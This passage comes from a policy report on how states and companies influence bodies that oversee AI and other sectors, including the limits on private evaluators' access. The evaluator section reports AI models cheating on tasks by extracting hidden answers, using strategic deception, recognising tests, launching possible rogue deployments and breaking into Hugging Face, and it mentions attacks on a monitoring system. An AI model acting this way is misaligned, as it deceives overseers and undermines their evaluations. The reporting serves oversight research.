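The review deserves some weight but not complete trust, because WHO's Director-General had appointed the reviewers. In WHO's favour, its criteria for a pandemic concerned how far a virus had spread, and by June 2009 this one was spreading in several parts of the world, so WHO could have made the same declaration without any help from drug companies. The payments to the experts who wrote the 2004 guidance are well documented, but nobody has shown that the guidance would have been different without them.

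Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their products, so the scientists who know a drug best have often worked with its maker. Banning everyone with industry ties would have deprived WHO of their expertise. WHO could instead have let those scientists present evidence while others wrote the recommendations. An AI body could divide the work in the same way between developers' staff and its own evaluators.

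The secrecy is a harder problem, because WHO hid the advisers' identities and outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. When the ties of other WHO advisers came to light, the secrecy itself looked suspicious. The EU's Court of Justice hides how individual judges vote, which protects them from their governments, but the public knows who the judges are.

### State sponsors and the International Seabed Authority

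The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters, an area that covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). Companies want the metal-rich lumps, called nodules, that lie there. A company can apply only if a member state sponsors it, and that state must make sure the company obeys the rules. A company that receives an exploration contract becomes a contractor of the Authority.

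The founders of the International Seabed Authority wanted a government to answer for each company, but that government can be much weaker than the company. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. International judges advised in 2011 that poor states have the same duty of supervision as rich ones. Otherwise, they warned, companies would seek sponsorship from states with looser rules, much as shipowners do when they choose where to register their ships.

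Sponsorship demonstrably gave the company some influence over the timetable. In 2021 Nauru invoked a treaty clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The clause let one state, acting for one contractor, impose a deadline on roughly 170 members. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a mining code, so invoking the clause did not determine the result.

The voting rules also favour applicants. A mining plan recommended by the Authority's expert commission goes ahead unless two thirds of the voting members of the Authority's 36-state council reject it, including a majority in each of the council's groups. A small group of sympathetic states can therefore protect a recommendation. This gives companies a reason to try to influence the commission and the secretariat that supports it.

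In August 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the secretariat had given the company's executives data on valuable parts of the seabed that the Authority was supposed to reserve for developing countries. The company later gained access to such areas through its sponsors. Michael Lodge, the Secretary-General, denied that the secretariat had acted improperly. If the report is right, the company received an advantage, which is much stronger evidence of capture than friendly contact between officials and executives. Some contact was unavoidable, because the Authority gets most of its information about the deep seabed from contractors. The Metals Company says it has spent more than a decade on environmental studies there, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

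Lodge sought a third term in 2024, nominated by Kiribati. On 2 August members instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had promised more transparency, by 79 votes to 34. The vote was secret and members may have had several motives, but the result shows that control over appointments, which can be used to corrupt a secretariat, can also be used to fix one.

The company soon had another way to seek permission to mine the seabed. The United States never joined the treaty that created the Authority, and a 1980 US law lets it license seabed mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up such permits, as The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres.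 It raised the area to 65,000 in 2026.

Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, claiming that the American ocean agency had moved the application forward without releasing the documents the public needed to assess it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

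The International Seabed Authority's new Secretary-General could make the secretariat more impartial, but she could not stop a company from applying to a government outside the treaty. The Metals Company had to set up an American subsidiary to apply to the United States. If the United States stayed out of an AI body, most of the leading developers would not need to take that step, because they are already based there.

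## AI oversight bodies set up by governments

If a government keeps foreign evaluators away from its AI developers' models, those developers do not need to find a friendlier state. In September 2026, the press reported that the American government had kept Britain's AI Security Institute away from American models by making a request to two companies.

The institute is one of several bodies that governments have set up since 2023 to test AI models, study their effects or enforce rules on their developers, but none is an international inspectorate. Britain and the United States each have a national institute, the European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the UN's scientific panel writes reports, and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai is only starting. Much of the evidence about them therefore comes from single events, or from founding texts that nobody has yet had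 to apply under pressure.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government opened the institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI safety summit. It grew out of a taskforce that had been promised £100 million of public money. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, it is the best-funded government-backed body of its kind in the world.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change its budget, leadership and tasks by ordinary administrative decisions, and it cannot make a company hand over a model. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but Parliament has not passed such a law. The institute therefore has almost no formal independence,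 and little would stop ministers from interfering with its findings if they tried.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Britain may have wanted to please Washington. But the institute had already been working mostly on those dangers, so the new name is weak evidence that anyone outside Britain changed its work.

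Its dependence on foreign models is a more serious weakness. The most capable models it tests come from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is also American. Britain can fund more evaluators, but that doesn't guarantee they will have new models to test.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of Mythos, a powerful model in its Claude family, and had not explained why.

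In late September, Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. That week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed at the UN General Assembly that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety and regulation.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release.

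Different people stand behind different parts of this story.

| Claim | Who reported or confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Washington asked the companies to withhold models | Politico reported it, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic kept back a version of Mythos | Bloomberg reported it |
| Britain has early access again | Narayan said so publicly |
| Washington reversed its request | The *Telegraph* reported it; the White House did not immediately comment |
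| Narayan's lobbying brought about the reversal | The *Telegraph* reported it; Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together |

OpenAI declined to comment on the original request. Bloomberg's two reports differ on how firm the request was. In Business Standard, the administration "requested" that the companies hold models back, while in NDTV Profit it "told" them to. It is unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything as a result. No one has shown that the request explains the missing version of Mythos, which Bloomberg had reported first, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons.

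Washington's reported reason was to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. This concern is reasonable, because every additional organisation with access to a model is another possible target for thieves. But a review without a deadline can use up the time a foreign evaluator needs. If a company planned to release a model in four weeks and the American review took three, the British evaluators would have one week left, even though nobody had refused them access.

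The United States has no seat in the institute and does not fund it. It influenced the institute through its access to information, which depended on companies under US jurisdiction. The institute kept its staff, money and mandate, so this was a brief case of hollowing-out. There is no sign that anyone changed a finding. Stone's theory of informal influence describes the case fairly well, since a powerful state made an exception to an established practice on a matter it cared about. Britain had no legal right to the models, so it then had to rely on persuasion. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

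A treaty could oblige governments to let their developers share models with an international evaluator. A request like Washington's would then breach the treaty, and other members could call it a breach and perhaps punish it. The request might still keep a model from the evaluator long enough for it to be released untested.

### The American institute and the international network

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. The center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national security risks. It now also evaluates the AI systems of "adversaries" and studies how the United States compares with its competitors, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create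 new 'Innovation Centre'*.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Capacity Media also cites an earlier *Wired* report that the institute's managers had told staff to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they tested.

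A national agency is supposed to serve its own country, and an elected government may change what the agency does, so this was not capture in the sense used for international bodies. Serving one country becomes a problem when an international body relies on national institutes for its evidence. In September 2025, for example, the American center evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models tested to follow malicious instructions. The result may well be correct. But if American evaluators mostly looked for faults in Chinese models and Chinese evaluators mostly looked for faults in American ones, an international body could receive accurate reports from both and still get a poor picture of which models were most dangerous. To avoid this, the body would need to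 choose some of the tested models itself.

In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. They wanted to develop common testing methods and try them out jointly. The network has no treaty and no authority to require anyone to hand over a model.

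In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British institute, the American institute and the network had all dropped the word "safety" within about ten months. The United States stayed in, and joint technical work could continue under the new name. Perhaps the narrower description made it easier for an administration that disliked "AI safety" to remain a member. If so, the other governments kept American expertise by accepting a less ambitious purpose. It is hard to tell how much changed besides the vocabulary.

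### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a very different kind of body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to a signing on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the agreement had 38 signatories.

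President Xi Jinping presented the organization as a response to the Global South's call. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres attended the signing and called the new body a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. Guterres also said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described its main articles:

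- **Organs.** There is a Council, in which the member states take decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council may set up further bodies.
- **Head.** The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Council's own rules of procedure will presumably settle the chair's powers.
- **Voting.** Two thirds of the members must be present. They decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by two thirds of those present and voting.
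- **Money.** Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The organization may also earn money from joint projects and take contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, if the Council approves.
- **Entry and exit.** Any state may apply, and the Council decides on applications. A member may leave after at least a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes.

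The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first founding member to approve it. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, which keeps the treaty's official records. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's resolution, so it is uncertain whether a third state has ratified it.

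This low threshold could matter more than the voting rule. Magliveras worries that the organization might start with only three members, two of which would be enough for a meeting. Both would have to agree on a decision unless one abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two thirds, so he seems slightly off in thinking that a single vote could be enough. The two-thirds rule also means that the smallest possible majority among the original 29 signatories would be 14 votes, not the 13 he gives, if everyone present voted. But he is right that a very small group could take the first decisions, which will probably include the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions.

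Latecomers might find such decisions hard to undo. If all 38 signatories eventually joined, attended and voted, changing a rule under the ordinary procedure would take 26 votes, so 13 members could block a change. China proposed the organization, hosts it and ratified first, so it will almost certainly be present when the founding members write those rules. It has no veto under the articles that Magliveras describes, but it may have enough influence without one.

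The funding clause is unusually open to contributions from companies. Contributions must not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organization's purposes. That would rule out a crude bribe, but it might not rule out a chip maker's gift to train officials to use its chips, since wider access to AI is one of those purposes. Donors to the World Health Organization have gained a great deal of influence by paying only for activities already within its mandate.

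The World AI Cooperation Organization has little oversight power to capture so far. It deals only with civilian AI, and its functions under the agreement are mostly sharing technology, building skills and coordinating policy. Magliveras mentions no right to inspect data centres or test models. States and companies will probably first have reason to compete for influence over its work on technical standards, which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists among its main functions. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement calls the organization "independent", but that word alone does not protect its staff from instructions.

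### A low score for formal structure

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organization with 14 other AI governance bodies and texts. Each could earn up to 5 points, one for every item it had on a short checklist: defined members, rules for voting, its own budget, a secretariat and a published charter. WAICO got 1, the same as China's 2023 initiative and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. The UN's scientific panel and the network of safety institutes got 3, and the EU's AI Act got 5.

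The study dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, and the researchers scored the organization from China's announcements. The agreement that Magliveras describes would probably score 4 or 5 on the same checklist. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to score the cases, and did not test whether other people would give the same scores.

An organization could score highly without being independent. The checklist covers whether a body has a budget and voting rules, but not who can cut the budget or whom the rules favour. The captured inspectorate in the Northland and Southland example could easily get full marks.

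Guey and colleagues also scored each body by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The Shanghai organization scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. From this they predicted that the organization's members would be mainly developing countries, that it would set no political test for joining, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly richer democracies. The first two predictions seem to have held so far. The third is less clear, because Brazil and Serbia belong to both. The Shanghai organization seems unlikely to begin intrusive inspections, whatever its voting rules, because its founders care so much about sovereignty.

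### The United Nations scientific panel

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a panel of 40 experts, Xinhua reported. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the panel's reports.

The UN invited applications and received more than 2,600. Staff from the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them. Guterres then put forward 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, and none may work for the UN.

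Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the rules do not ban people who work for AI companies. The World Health Organization's experience with its pandemic advisers suggests that disclosure is useful mainly if outsiders can read it before the experts give their advice. It does not settle what should happen when a member declares a conflict on the subject of a chapter.

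In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 70 other members did not vote, so the margin overstates support across the whole UN. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence.

The United States was able to empty the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, but its opposition did not keep anyone off the panel, because the General Assembly needed only a majority to approve the members. Guterres had also proposed the experts as one list, which made it harder for states to bargain over individual names.

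There is no public evidence that a government has since changed the panel's findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because the panel had published only a preliminary report by the end of November 2026, and outsiders would struggle to notice a quiet change to a draft. The next round of appointments, due in 2029, may be more revealing. Guterres's successor as Secretary-General will propose the list of experts. The United States and China can't block that list, but each can veto candidates for Secretary-General, which gives them some influence over who chooses the experts.

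### Washington's case against global governance

American officials have openly objected to international governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". In the debate on the panel, Lovelace made the narrower objection that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." In September 2026 President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

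The administration also argues against heavy regulation on economic grounds. Vance said in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". At the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, Washington again argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

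Part of this case is strong. Voters would find it hard to hold an international body to account, and its mistakes would harm the United States more than most countries because so many leading developers are American. The model by Malis and colleagues also suggests that a dominant state in this position may do better outside such a body.

The argument is weaker against a body that only checks whether other countries are keeping an agreement. Such a body would give the United States information about China that American regulators could not easily get by themselves.

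The Trump administration does not seem to oppose all oversight. It reportedly wanted to review new models before Britain saw them, and in October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Its disagreement is largely about who should be in charge. That leaves some room for American authorities to inspect American companies while an international body checks those inspections, although nothing Trump has said suggests that he wants this.

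### The European AI Office

Of these governments and groups of governments, only the European Union has given an AI body strong legal powers over the developers of large models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024 within one of its own departments. The Office has no separate legal personality, and its head is a Commission official. Any action the Office takes against a developer under the AI Act is formally the Commission's.

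The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so no government can simply order the Office to drop a case. But no similar rule protects the Office from the commissioners, who also negotiate trade with the United States and want AI companies to invest in Europe. In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A commissioner might therefore hesitate over a justified fine even if no developer has approached the Office.

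Each member state has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Board advises the Commission, issues recommendations and helps national authorities apply the law consistently. It cannot cancel a decision against a developer, which leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion, though a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

A scientific panel of experts also advises the Office. The Commission chooses the experts, who must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions. If they think a model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Office then decides what to do, and the experts cannot open a case themselves. But they can make it embarrassing for the Office to ignore a danger, at least if the alert becomes public.

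The Commission may demand documents from a developer and test a model or appoint outside experts to do so. It may ask for access to the model through its interface, or for its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, and developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. A full case, from the first request for documents to a fine, would normally take much longer than the four months since the powers began, so the lack of any publicly known fine is not evidence that the Office is timid or captured.

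### Which levers states and companies have used

The table shows which of the six levers anyone is known to have used on each body. "Leaving" includes a company's decision to stop cooperating.

| Body | Known use | Available, with no well-documented use | Hardly applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Information, by the United States | Appointments, money, staffing, leaving | Votes |
| American institute | None; its own government changed its mission directly | Appointments, money, staffing, information, leaving | Votes |
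| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | Votes, appointments, money, staffing, leaving | Information, while it inspects nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Appointments, by the United States and Paraguay, without success | Votes, money, staffing, information | Leaving |
| European AI Office | None | Appointments, money, staffing, information, leaving | Votes, because the Board only advises |

Two known cases among five bodies are far too few to estimate how often states interfere. The count also leaves out quiet pressure and officials who anticipate what a government wants, as the World Bank's staff apparently do. The Shanghai organization has no known cases because it is so new.

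The American and British governments also changed their institutes' names and missions without needing any of the six levers, because a minister can directly instruct a body inside a ministry. An international body would be better protected against such changes, since several governments would have to agree to them. However, it would be no better protected than the British institute against a developer's home government.

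The European AI Office may face that problem before any international body does. If it demanded access to an unreleased American model and the US government told the developer not to comply, the company would have to defy its own government or risk losing the European market, a threat Britain could not make in September.

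## AI evaluators that depend on companies for access

Private evaluators do much of the outside testing of advanced AI. Unlike the European AI Office, they have no legal right to demand access to a model, so they see only what developers agree to show them. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, have published a good deal about their working conditions. METR, an American nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend.

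METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Without the developer's permission, an evaluator can test a closed model only after its release, and only in the version that customers get.

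### What developers can withhold

The simplest way for a company to restrict evaluators is to limit their time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for safety checks that had earlier taken months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model remarked so often on probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results without many more experiments. Apollo's *Scheming research* records that it "declined to provide any formal assessment", and Anthropic released the model without one. More time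 might have helped, though it would not have stopped the model from recognising tests.

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit also had little time to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or hard to understand.

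The version of the model that an evaluator receives also matters. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. OpenAI had supplied a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would probably have missed some of the cheating and overestimated the model.

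Evaluators cannot answer some questions by testing a model, such as what it has done inside the company. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR later reviewed Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. That account relied heavily on a staff survey and other evidence that Anthropic published only in summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. In reviews like these, the company writes the argument and the evaluator criticises it, so a danger the company has overlooked may never come up.

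Evaluators will probably need internal records more as models improve. METR found it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for someone to notice. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would have to find out whether it had merely learned to hide its misbehaviour, and METR does not think anyone can settle this by testing a model shortly before release.

### Permission to publish

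METR signed a confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post about the results. Both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI had described similar terms a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said outside testers needed its approval to publish results obtained before a release, and that it had the final say on what went into its system cards.

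METR got better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they used internally. The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments hard to shut down.

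Any of the four could also have left the study without METR telling anyone, so readers could not have held a company's absence against it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges a subtler influence: METR's need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It could make these choices without any company asking, much as World Bank staff could anticipate what Washington wanted without being told.

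Companies do still publish some unwelcome findings. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Anthropic published this in its system card, along with Apollo's advice not to release that version. Developers also gain from outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because the company worked with a range of external testers. An evaluator can deny a company this benefit by refusing to take part, but the threat is weak if the company can find another evaluator.

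### Money and jobs

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and no money from AI companies, but it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models. Its donors include foundations and wealthy individuals, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

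Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as they do in established industries. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI offers its assessors money or subsidised computing and says that the amount never depends on the result. Of the 16 system-card assessments that Apollo lists from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. This suggests that Apollo would lose much of its access if OpenAI stopped working with it, though the counts do not measure income.

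Some evaluators have larger commercial ties. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone working inside a developer as an evaluator should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic also invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Its rival OpenAI now uses Goodfire as an assessor and reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

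People also move between evaluators and developers, though nobody seems to have published a count. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. When she left, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company, which she now believes is probably unenforceable. She later sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any conflict of interest. Mikita Balesni left Apollo and Tomek Korbak left Britain's AI Security Institute, and both later joined OpenAI. Former evaluators like them know what an evaluator needs to see and can argue for it inside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

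In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators have lost information that no access agreement could replace.

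### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought considerable control over what these embedded evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

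Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
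| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

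OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. No assessor can read its internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore cannot report problems privately. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

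Apollo's rules for publishing are better than its rules for access. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal, and readers can draw their own conclusions. Readers could not do this with METR's earlier study, because companies were free to withdraw from it without an announcement.

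OpenAI's agreements are only weeks old, so it is too early to judge their results. METR has published several related pieces of work since Amodei's promise, including reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found new weaknesses.

### The White House accord

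On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
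2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and no outside authority approves the choice, sets the fee or has to agree to a dismissal. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. A company could replace a critical auditor without the public learning what the auditor had found.

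American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, through a committee of independent directors. But the law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and a public board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can ban them. The accord has no equivalent. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors, though her own firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from an accreditation system.

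The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already planning their own standards body for early 2027. If a law later adopts the companies' standards, the companies will have written much of that law.

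### The security case for limits

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to some information. Someone who stole a model's files could remove its safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model escaped from a test could help others repeat the attack. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because an evaluator may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

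Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for sensitive material, and METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for secrets before publication.

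These reasons justify secure machines, background checks and narrow redactions. They are a weaker argument for letting a company decide which employees an evaluator may talk to, since an evaluator cleared to examine an unreleased model could presumably be trusted with a private conversation. Slack is a harder case because it mixes safety evidence with trade secrets and employees' personal information. A company could still give evaluators a search tool that hides certain channels, as long as it told them which channels were hidden.

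### Studies of company influence on AI policy

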